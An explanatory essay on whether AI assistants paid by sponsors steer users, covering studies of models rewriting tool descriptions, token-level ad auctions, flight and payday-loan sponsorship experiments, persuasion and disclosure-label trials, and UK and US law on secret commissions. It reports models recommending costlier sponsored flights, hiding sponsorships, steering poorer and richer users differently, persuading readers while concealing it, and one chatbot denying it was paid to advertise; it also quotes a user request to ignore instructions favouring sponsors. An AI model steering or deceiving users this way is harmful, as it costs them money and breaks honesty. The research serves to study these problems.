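Their survey of tools is better evidence of conflicts of interest than of paid steering, because a tool's owner can add affiliate links to results the tool would have returned anyway. Paid items inserted among the results can change what the agent sees and in what order, but they found only 197 of these, on nine servers.

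An agent that chooses one booking service over another never sees the other's offers. *Toolflation* (2026) shows that rewriting tools' descriptions can change which one an agent chooses. AI agents acting for sellers rewrote the descriptions of tools for collecting data from Amazon, and other agents chose among the tools. Before the rewrites, the most capable tool was chosen about 63% of the time. Its share fell to between 11% and 49% with four of the five models that wrote the descriptions, and rose to 70% with the fifth. Nobody paid an operator in the experiment, but an operator that took money for a flattering description could exploit the same weakness.

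Labelling an item as sponsored can also reduce its sales. Qiu and Mei cite experiments by Allouah and colleagues in which shopping agents penalised items tagged "Sponsored" and rewarded items the platform endorsed. A sponsor would therefore rather buy an endorsement than a labelled ad, and a tool's owner who wants to keep sponsors has a reason to leave the label off.

### An auction for every word

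Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, designed an auction in which sponsors bid for influence over the text itself. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a probability and draws one. In the auction, each sponsor supplies its own model and a bid, and the system blends the models' probabilities in proportion to the bids:

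blended probability = (b<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>2</sub>) / (b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>),

where b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub> are the bids and p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the sponsors' models give the token.

Suppose both clinics take part, the text so far reads "For this operation, many patients choose", and each clinic's name is a single token. Clinic A bids 3, and its model gives "Clinic A" a probability of 0.8. Clinic B bids 1, and its model gives "Clinic A" a probability of 0.2. The blended probability is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 4, or 0.65. If clinic A tripled its bid to 9, the probability would rise only to 0.74, and no bid could raise it above the 0.8 that clinic A's own model assigns.

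Dütting and colleagues also adapt the rule that a winner pays only the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose the system prints "Clinic A" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.65, and it draws 0.5. Clinic A would have won with a bid just above 1, so it pays about 1 instead of 3. The system then repeats the process for the next token.

The bids influence every word of the finished paragraph, including the words around the clinic's name, so an honest label would have to cover the whole passage rather than a single sentence. Labeling the whole passage is easy in the setting Dütting and colleagues had in mind, a space already set aside for commercial content. Their example is a joint ad for an invented airline and resort. Labeling would be much harder if an operator applied the method to its ordinary answers.

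The auction is a theoretical design with a small demonstration. Later researchers have changed what advertisers bid on. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) criticizes the amount of communication needed to bid on every token, and lets advertisers bid on the finished text instead. Dütting and colleagues mention a design by Soumalias and others in which an ordinary model writes several answers and advertisers report which they prefer. If those preferences decide which answer the user gets, payment would change the advice even if the ordinary model wrote every word.

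*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps ads separate from the answer. The assistant first writes a reply without ads, and an auction then places ready-made ads between its paragraphs. Advertisers bid in advance on broad subjects and never see the user's question. If an airline bids $4 on air travel, and a gap is 75% likely to suit that subject, the system values the airline's ad there at $3. The operator can check each ad beforehand and label it.

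In a test with 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 possible positions, this auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop. An operator selling ads inside its answers therefore has no technical need to blend them into the text, but it might still do so if ads that users don't notice sell more.

### The flight experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the simplest way for payment to change an answer, through the operator's standing instructions, on 23 models from seven families. The user needed to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model could choose between two economy flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the unsponsored one $500 to $699, so the sponsored flight was about $750 more on average, or over twice the price.

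In one version, the researchers instructed the model to "prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". Two other wordings produced similar results. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's bias toward a particular airline would not distort the results. They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

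Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows some of the newer models. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the user asked to book with the unsponsored airline and the model often brought up the sponsored flight anyway.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship when bringing up the sponsored flight |
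|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

Claude 4.5 Opus protected users' money better than the other models in the table but was the least likely to tell them about the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast did the reverse. A regulator that tested only for disclosure would have rated Grok above Claude. Across all the models, 65% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. The models hid prices much less often, and Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights.

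The instructions did not include a request to disclose the sponsorship, so the figures show what these models did by default. An operator that wanted disclosure might get it by adding a sentence to the instructions.

Models also treated users differently according to their apparent income. They recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users with prestigious jobs, such as neurosurgeons, and to 48.6% of users such as fast-food workers and single parents. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models recommended the sponsored flight to better-off users more often when the models reasoned before answering.

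Income may not explain the whole gap, because the better-off users mostly wanted to fly for a holiday, a concert or a visit, while the poorer ones had a family emergency or an urgent problem at home. A model might steer people in trouble less often, whatever their income. A neurosurgeon who pays $750 extra for a similar flight has still received bad advice.

### The size of the commission

Wu and colleagues also told models that the booking company would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. They report the effect as regression coefficients, not simple percentages. Most models considered how much the extra cost would matter to a user of a given wealth, but they responded weakly and inconsistently to the commission. Some already chose the sponsored flight so often that a larger commission could hardly have increased the rate.

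*Just Ask for a Table*, a replication published in May 2026, gives the percentages for one old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| User's wealth | 1% commission | 10% commission | 20% commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 71% | 70% | 71% |
| $50,000 | 78% | 84% | 82% |
| $200,000 | 93% | 88% | 90% |

The user's wealth had a large effect and the commission almost none, but most of the increase came as wealth rose from $500 to $5,000, when the user became able to afford the sponsored flight.

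A doctor on commission would behave differently from GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a $1,350 ticket, a 1% commission is $13.50 and a 20% commission is $270. An adviser who cost a traveller $750 to earn $13.50 would have to value the traveller's dollar at less than 2 cents, an alpha below 0.02. Few people are that greedy, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably not comparing these amounts at all. It was instructed to favour certain airlines, and it did so if the user could pay.

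If a model ignores the size of a commission, small payments are more dangerous than they are in medicine. A doctor with an alpha of 1, who values a patient's benefit as much as their own income, won't send a patient to a clinic that is $200 worse for the patient in return for a $20 commission. With such a model, a $20 commission can steer as many patients as a $300 one, and only the operator that accepts the deal weighs the money against the harm.

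### Asking for a comparison table

The replication ran each experiment 100 times on each of twelve models: ten with openly available weights, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%.

The researchers then added a short request to the user's message.

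| Request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. For GPT-4o, it worked far better than the operator's instruction to act only in the customer's interest, which lowered the rate from 45% to 26%.

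However, the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked nearly as well without a table, so the experiment can't show how much the table itself helped. Price also works well for choosing between similar flights but poorly for choosing between surgeons. A patient who asked for a table of clinics would still have to decide how much a shorter wait mattered, and the model could choose columns that made clinic B look good.

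The defence also depends on the model having information about the better option. In these trials, the model was given both flights. If a payment has kept clinic A out of the search results, or a tool has left it off the list, a neutral table will compare only the remaining clinics. People who don't suspect a sponsor also have little reason to ask for a table.

The replication also gives reason to treat the exact percentages with caution. AI judges classified the answers, and three that read the same 1,000 replies put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed even more about hidden sponsorship, which one found in 5% of replies and the others in about a third. The effect of the table appeared in all three judges' classifications.

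### Is the model corrupt or just obedient?

A model earns nothing from the commission, so one can object that the flight experiments measured obedience and have little to do with corruption. A new employee would probably put partner airlines first if her manager asked her to, and operators reasonably want models that follow instructions.

The results on commissions and tests of newer models both support this objection. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested AI agents on audit judgements while somebody pressed them to change an estimate. Hinting at a job for the agent itself never made it give way more. Claude Opus called one such hint "a self-interest threat to my independence" and said it would report the hint.

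Models seem less alert to the interests of the people they work for. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes models that openly treat an executive's bonus as a business reason for a decision, without recognising a conflict of interest. In one trial, a model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000 and raise profits just enough for the chief executive to collect $250,000. The audit and bonus experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is tentative. Li also cites an experiment by Wadi and Ma (2026) that varied whom a shopping agent worked for. According to its title, giving the agent a role "induces sponsorship bias". This bias also looks more like loyalty to an employer than greed.

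Obedience doesn't fully explain why models go along. Wu and colleagues also told models to promote two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The users were short of money for rent, car repairs or a brother's insulin, or had just gambled away their savings. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of its answers, while each of the other nine models tested did so in at least 60%. A loan might conceivably help somebody who needs to buy insulin today, but it is hard to see how one would benefit a gambler who has just lost their savings, so a model that followed its instructions carefully would often have left the lenders out.

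When the researchers added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. They disobeyed the operator's clearest instruction, and the sponsor benefited.

For the patient, it makes no difference whether the model was following instructions or corrupt, because the advice changes by the same amount. Likewise, a British doctor who steers patients towards her employer's clinic breaks the GMC's rules even if her manager told her to do it.

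But the objection is right that most of the blame belongs to the operator, who knows about the $300, agrees to take it and writes the instruction. A model's resistance to such instructions is a weak safeguard, because the operator can reword them or switch to a more compliant model. Wu and colleagues similarly want to hold accountable the websites that use these models as well as the companies that build them.

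Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* reports a proposal to require agents either to work for their users or to make it clear that they work for a company. A traveller can guess that an airline's own assistant works for the airline, but a patient who asks a general assistant where to have an operation has no such clue, and it may have given her impartial help with everything else that day.

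## Do sponsorship labels protect people who ask an assistant for advice?

A patient who asks an assistant where to have an operation could learn from a sponsorship label that the recommended clinic pays for referrals. Experiments with sponsored chatbots suggest that she would often follow the advice anyway. Labels helped people recognise what a chatbot was promoting but barely changed what they chose. A fuller disclosure, which quoted the chatbot's instructions, halved the chatbot's influence, but that experiment was about politics.

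### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose, whereas the flight experiments measured what models recommended. The researchers ran two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books, and published their predictions and methods beforehand. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers' software randomly picked a fifth of the titles on offer to be "sponsored".

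Some readers used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The simplest version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another version was told to persuade readers to pick a sponsored book. One group used this persuasive chatbot with an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. For a separate group, the persuasive chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing.

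| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Readers who picked at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time. Giving sponsored books a better position hardly raised that share, in the search engine or the chat, but persuasion tripled it. The effect of persuasion did not differ clearly among the five models, although they had differed a lot in the flight experiments, where the instruction was milder.

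With the warning and labels, more than half of readers still chose a sponsored book. The 5.7-point fall could be due to chance, but that doesn't prove labels are useless. Salvi and colleagues planned the study to detect a difference of about 10 points, and their standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. They also tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of readers choosing a sponsored book.

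The labels roughly doubled the detection score, but the score is hard to interpret because it didn't directly measure whether readers saw the labels. Readers first said whether they had noticed any bias. Those who had then named the books they thought the chatbot favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero, including readers who saw every label and still thought the advice was fair. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people noticed the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot argued.

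Much of the persuasion also happened where there was no label. The persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. It often added warnings to the unsponsored books or described them flatly, and conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. The researchers did not vary these techniques at random, so they can't be sure that they caused the choices. Outright fabrication was rare in the experiment. An assistant could also steer patients without lying, by dwelling on clinic A's longer waiting list and accurately labelling clinic B as sponsored.

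The chatbot was somewhat less persuasive when it hid its persuasion, because it toned down its sales talk. If the same rates applied to clinic B's $300 commission, the subtle version would bring in about 20 fewer bookings per 100 users, and the operator would lose about $6,150 in commissions. About eight fewer users would become suspicious, since 14.6% of readers noticed bias instead of 22.3%. Concealment would therefore pay only if each suspicious user cost the operator more than about $800. An operator worried about journalists or regulators might value avoiding suspicion that highly.

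After choosing, readers could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among readers who had seen the labels, so they apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

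Salvi and colleagues have fairly weak evidence for their claim that the chatbot created real conviction. People it had persuaded kept their books as often as anyone else, but about two thirds of readers preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most did not care much about their choice. The sponsored books were also no worse than the others on average, which gave readers little reason to resist. A patient has more reason to resist a bad recommendation but is less able to recognise one. A single session also can't show whether people become warier of a chatbot that keeps selling them things or come to trust it more.

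### Labels that people miss

Salvi's readers had an advance warning and a label beside each promoted book. A small link in the corner of the screen does less to protect people. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Participants thought they were assessing its personality. One group used a chatbot with no ads. A second group's chatbot worked products into its answers without saying so. A third group's chatbot also worked in products, but it put a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer with an ad.

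Of the people whose answers carried the link, 49% did not notice it, and no more than four people clicked on it. Most people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many did not recognize them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed that the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others thought the advertisers' links were references.

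This may be why hidden ads did not hurt the chatbot's ratings. When it ran on GPT-4o, people rated the version with hidden ads as the most credible and helpful, followed by the version with labelled ads and then the version without ads. The versions with ads did not have this advantage on the older GPT-3.5. Each combination of model and ad type had only about 30 participants, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

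People are much less favourable when asked about such ads directly. In a survey of 48 people by Xu and colleagues, 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. Participants in the chatbot experiment also became critical once the questions mentioned advertising. An operator that tracked only satisfaction scores would therefore see little sign of a problem.

About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the ads, far more than clicked on the link. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A patient who suspects a commission may well ask the assistant too, so a truthful answer could matter more than a better-designed link. Tang and colleagues recommend building explanations of the ads into the conversation.

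*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026) suggests that users look for faint disclosure text and be more suspicious of a small or new brand than of a famous one, because a model's training data will include a lot about famous brands anyway. The advice about brands may help with calorie-counting apps, but few patients know which local clinics are well known.

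People were already bad at recognising paid content before chatbots. *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023) cites a study of German searchers in which fewer than 2% could reliably tell ads from ordinary results, even though each ad had its own place in the list. A chatbot's ads are more like sponsored articles, which imitate the look of the journalism around them, a technique called native advertising. According to *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), ads in text work better the more closely they fit what surrounds them. Publishers had to write each sponsored article by hand, but a language model can fit an ad to every answer.

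### Where a labelled ad ends up

A label can also affect where the operator puts the ad. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same ad at the front of the answer, early, late or after it in each of 258 conversations. People compared two versions at a time, with and without a "Sponsored" marker, and made 18,576 judgements. The researchers turned these into preference scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so 0.25 means that people neither favoured nor avoided a position.

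| Position of the ad | Preference without label | Preference with label |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People liked the ad best within the answer when it was unlabelled, but after the answer when it was labelled. They also thought they would be most likely to click on a labelled ad there. A compulsory label could therefore give an operator a commercial reason to move ads out of its answers, even if users ignored the label. The patient would then see something closer to a separate ad, as long as the operator didn't also bias the answer. Ai and colleagues kept the answers fixed, so their results don't show whether labels would discourage that too.

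An operator that used AI models to stand in for users would probably miss this change. Seven of the eight models tested preferred the ad after the answer, labeled or not. Even the most consistent model changed about a quarter of its judgments when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

### A fund that was always worse

Following the chatbot cost the book readers little. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a choice with a wrong answer. Investors in their online experiment decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers. Both funds tracked the same invented index but charged different fees, and the final value was

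(investment − order charge) × (1 − management fee) × growth,

where growth was the same for both funds. One provider charged 2 units per order and a 9% management fee, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 100 units each period, the first fund keeps 98 × 0.91, or 89.2, before growth, and the second keeps 94 × 0.97, or 91.2. The second fund is therefore better whatever the market does. For someone investing 45 units, the first is better, with 39.1 against 37.8.

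Some investors had no adviser. Others consulted a GPT-5 mini chatbot that the researchers had told to promote one of the two funds, picked at random. For some of these investors, the chatbot belonged to their bank, and the researchers told them that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. In other groups, the adviser was a person who earned £2.50 if the investor picked a particular fund, and the investor knew the adviser's bonus depended on the choice.

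| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no bank mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, bonus disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Layperson, bonus disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser, bonus disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. An honest chatbot would have helped many investors, but one with a conflict of interest led about two thirds to make a choice certain to cost them money. Even people who would have done well alone were vulnerable. Among those who had invested enough for the low management fee to pay off, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the other fund.

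Disclosing the bank's bonus made no measurable difference. However, investors did not learn which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they had a reason to trust the chatbot less but could not tell which fund it was biased toward. The comparison also changed whether the chatbot was anonymous or a bank's, and some investors may have trusted the bank's more, which would have offset the warning. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a general notice such as "we may earn money from your choice", but weaker evidence against a label that identifies the product that earns the bonus.

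The chatbot steered people more effectively than the laypeople did. Its lead over the professionals was smaller, and when both promoted the worse fund, the difference could be due to chance. The study by Greubel and colleagues included only 200 professionals, who were self-described financial advisers. But an operator could give the same chatbot to millions of customers at once.

### How chatbots differ from paid human advisers

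The book readers were told in a notice which way the chatbot leaned, but they still discounted its advice too little. The people who estimated the value of coins in a jar made the same mistake after a similar notice about their adviser.

In other ways, a chatbot's label seems less harmful than a person's disclosure. Disclosure created pressure to comply in the Pittsburgh lottery experiments, but the book readers showed no sign of it. With labels, the share of readers who chose a sponsored title fell slightly, if it changed at all.

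The chatbot promoted sponsored books in almost the same way with labels as without them, whereas the coin-jar advisers pushed harder after a disclosure. An operator that lost sales because of the labels could still give the chatbot a more forceful instruction. With labels, the chatbot sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality. Some patients similarly take drug company payments as a sign that a doctor is good.

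As in Pittsburgh, trust and behaviour can change separately. *How Sponsored Content Affects Consumer Decisions in AI-Powered Retail*, from the German research institute NIM, reports an experiment in which 555 people imagined buying a tablet with help from a digital sales assistant. A sponsorship label did not directly affect whether they followed the assistant's recommendation, but it made the assistant seem less honest, and people who doubted its honesty were less likely to follow it. The results did not differ significantly between labelling the recommended tablet and labelling a different one, so a label could also undermine an unpaid recommendation.

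The loss of trust disappeared when the assistant was a talking avatar. Labels may therefore protect people even less as assistants become more lifelike, although NIM tested only one avatar and did not study real purchases.

Warnings about a different fault in chatbots had a similar result. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect. Warnings about the flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

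### A disclosure that halved the effect

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a more revealing notice. The researchers had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. They instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that aim. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

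Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but it added almost no information because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its purpose. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

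These people stayed engaged, writing slightly more messages than the group with no notice and arguing back more. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

The book readers knew which titles the chatbot was promoting but never saw its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure included the instructions, which may explain why it worked better, and the order to conceal the persuasion may have been especially damning. They disclosed everything together, so they can't tell which part mattered. The subject may also have helped, because people often have views on public policy to fall back on, while a patient may have no opinion about two clinics she has never heard of. Even with this disclosure, the chatbot kept half its influence.

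A comparable notice for the patient would tell her that the operator had instructed the assistant to recommend clinic B, to stress its short waiting list and not to mention the payment. Few operators would want to publish that, and some might drop the instruction instead, so the notice could protect even patients who never read it. But people may stop paying attention to the notice after seeing it many times, and it works only if the operator tells the truth and there is an instruction to quote. If the operator has trained the model to favour clinic B, or a payment has pushed clinic A out of the search results, the instructions could show no sign of bias.

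None of these experiments tested labels on a medical choice. The closest evidence comes from *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a month-long field experiment in which researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before a doctor's appointment. The care those patients received shifted in the direction of the chatbot's advice. No sponsor was involved, but the result suggests that paid advice could also influence the care patients receive. The doctor would not see a label shown in the chat and would hear only that the patient had read good things about clinic B.

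## Which laws already cover an assistant that is paid to steer?

A patient whose assistant recommends clinic B for a commission may have legal protection, even if a disclosure label does little to help her. That protection depends on what duties the assistant's operator owes her, what the operator has told her and who pays for her surgery.

A seller must be honest with a buyer but doesn't have to put the buyer's interests first, so a shoe shop can recommend the pair with the highest mark-up as long as it doesn't lie about it. American courts have often held doctors to a stricter standard by treating them as fiduciaries, people who have undertaken to act for someone else and must put that person's interests before their own. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court held that a doctor must tell a patient about financial interests that might affect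 his medical judgement. An AI assistant gives advice like a doctor, but a company runs it for profit.

### Car dealers and their lenders

Most people in Britain buy their cars on credit, and the dealer often arranges the loan in return for a commission from the lender. Three customers who had heard nothing about the commission, or only that there might be one, sued their lenders and won in the Court of Appeal. The UK Supreme Court reversed most of that decision in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025).

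The customers had argued that the commissions were bribes. In English civil law, a bribe or "secret commission" is a payment to an agent or other fiduciary without the knowledge and consent of the person they act for. The victim can recover the amount from whoever paid it. The lenders asked the court to abolish this rule, but the judges kept it because strict remedies deter payments that would undermine business.

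But they held that only a fiduciary can take a bribe in this sense. Being able to influence someone's decision does not make a person a fiduciary. Even a contract to give disinterested advice does not do so by itself, although breaking it could lead to other claims.

The court decided that the car dealers were not fiduciaries. Any customer could see that the dealer wanted to sell a car at a profit, and arranging a loan was part of making the sale. The dealers never promised to put their own interests aside, and in the court's view, no reasonable onlooker would read that promise into an offer to find the best loan.

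One customer, Mr Johnson, still won under the Consumer Credit Act, which lets courts correct an unfair relationship between a lender and a borrower. The dealer's commission on his car loan was £1,650.95, according to Cooley's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commissions*. That was a quarter of the amount he borrowed and 55% of the interest and fees he was due to pay. The judges considered the commission's size a powerful sign of unfairness, but said that failing to disclose a commission does not always make a loan unfair.

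The paperwork was also misleading. It told Johnson that the dealer used a "select panel of lenders" and would recommend the product that best met his needs, but the dealer had to give one lender the first chance to make the loan. Johnson had not read the documents, which counted against him, but the judges doubted that a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to read and understand them. They ordered the lender to pay him the commission with interest.

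Judges who reasoned this way would probably have little sympathy for an operator that buried a notice about commissions in its terms of service. But the section Johnson relied on covers credit agreements, so a patient who paid clinic B from her savings could not use it.

### Compensation on hold

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, set up a compensation scheme for other borrowers on 30 March 2026. According to the FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026), 12.1 million loans made between April 2007 and November 2024 qualify, with an average payout of about £830 per loan. If three quarters of those borrowers claim, lenders will pay them £7.5 billion. Running the scheme would cost another £1.6 billion, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026).

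Borrowers qualify if nobody clearly told them about one of three arrangements: the dealer could raise the interest rate to earn more commission, the dealer had a tie to one lender, or the dealer received a high commission. The FCA defines a high commission as at least 39% of the cost of credit and at least 10% of the loan.

The scheme generally excludes commissions of £150 or less on loans made since April 2014, because the FCA thinks such small sums are unlikely to have influenced the broker or the customer. This exclusion is reasonable for car dealers but would be a poor rule for AI assistants, because the models in the flight experiments barely responded to the size of the commission.

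Lenders don't yet have to pay anyone under the scheme. The finance arms of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole have challenged it, as has the consumer group Consumer Voice. On 2 July, the Upper Tribunal suspended parts of the scheme on terms the FCA agreed with the challengers (FCA, *PS26/3*, 2026). The tribunal will hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*, 2026). It delayed the hearing so that experts could give evidence and the FCA would have to explain its calculations, according to Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty*.

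In November the FCA found errors in those calculations. The data it had used to estimate how much borrowers overpaid had some loans in the wrong category. Business Quarter reports that correcting the errors should change the average payment by less than £10.

If the FCA wins and nobody appeals, payments should begin in 2027. If it loses, it may tell lenders to settle complaints individually, because a revised scheme could delay compensation until 2028 or later, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* (2026). Some borrowers took out their loans in 2007, so they will have waited at least 20 years.

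### Does the operator owe the user loyalty?

The table applies some of the court's main considerations to an ordinary assistant and to an agent that can spend the user's money.

| What the court considered | Car dealer | Assistant that answers questions | Agent that books and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the customer see a financial interest in the deal? | Yes, the dealer was selling the car | Not if the operator hides the commission | Not if the operator hides the commission |
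| Did the adviser promise to put its own interests aside? | No | Depends on what the operator tells users | Depends on what the operator tells users |
| Did the adviser manage the customer's affairs? | No, the customer signed the contract | Usually not, because the user decides | Yes, to the extent that the user lets it choose and pay |

A user who asks about clinics is not bargaining with the operator and may not see anyone trying to sell her something. Some operators have also made promises that the dealers did not. OpenAI tells users that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic promises that advertisers will not influence Claude's. If either company secretly took commissions, a user could argue that she relied on an undertaking to give disinterested advice. The UK Supreme Court accepted that a duty to give such advice can be fiduciary, and that new kinds of fiduciary relationship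 can arise.

A&O Shearman's *No bribery or breach of fiduciary duty* adds that the duty may arise when someone exercises judgement or discretion in another person's decision. An assistant that recommends one clinic out of all those in a city arguably exercises such judgement for the patient, even though she makes the booking.

There are good arguments on the other side. The Supreme Court said it is normally inappropriate to expect a business to put its customers' interests before its own. A promise about advertisers is also narrower than a promise of loyalty, since an operator could keep the first and still use the assistant's answers to sell its own subscriptions. Courts consider the terms of the contract, so an operator could include a term saying that it does not act on the user's behalf.

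A duty of loyalty would also be a heavy burden for a company with a billion users. A fiduciary may not profit from the position, or have a conflict of interest, without the client's fully informed consent. Even ads shown separately from the assistant's recommendations might then require a much fuller explanation than a label, and some operators might stop offering free advice. A court could avoid part of this problem by applying the duty only to recommendations, which would leave the operator free to sell ads elsewhere on the screen.

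The case against a fiduciary duty seems much weaker for an agent that a patient trusts with $2,000 and tells to book the best clinic than for an assistant that answers a passing question about vacuum cleaners. The patient has handed over part of her affairs, which is central to the court's definition. The company that offers the service can owe her a legal duty, although the model can't.

If the operator were a fiduciary, clinic B could owe the patient its $300 commission even if she couldn't prove that clinic A was better. A notice that the operator "may earn a commission" would not protect the operator or the clinic. They would have to disclose all the material facts, presumably including who was paying and how much, and get her informed consent. The law has good reason to demand more than a general notice, which made no measurable difference to investors in Greubel and colleagues' study.

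### Selling the top of a ranking

American consumer law can protect the patient even if the operator owes her no duty of loyalty. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement or an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this law in 2020 to LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU called its rankings "objective" and "unbiased". The FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020) alleges that it sold higher positions and better star ratings, and added or removed companies according to what they paid. Mon (2020), in *New FTC Settlement Targets Fake Ratings and Reviews*, writes that the rankings depended on how much a lender would pay per click.

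After LendEDU learned of the investigation, it added a notice suggesting that payments might affect its ratings, but the FTC did not consider that sufficient. Under the settlement, LendEDU paid $350,000 and had to disclose how compensation influenced its content. According to the FTC, the order also prohibits LendEDU from misrepresenting that influence, but it does not ban the company from selling places in its rankings. American consumer law therefore lets a comparison site take payment for recommendations if it discloses this, while the AMA forbids doctors to take payment for referrals even if they disclose it.

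An operator that promised unpaid answers but took money to steer them would be doing almost exactly what the FTC accused LendEDU of. If the operator had promised nothing, the FTC would have to show that users reasonably expect recommendations to be unpaid. Tang and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that they do, since many participants did not recognise the products in a chatbot's answers as advertising.

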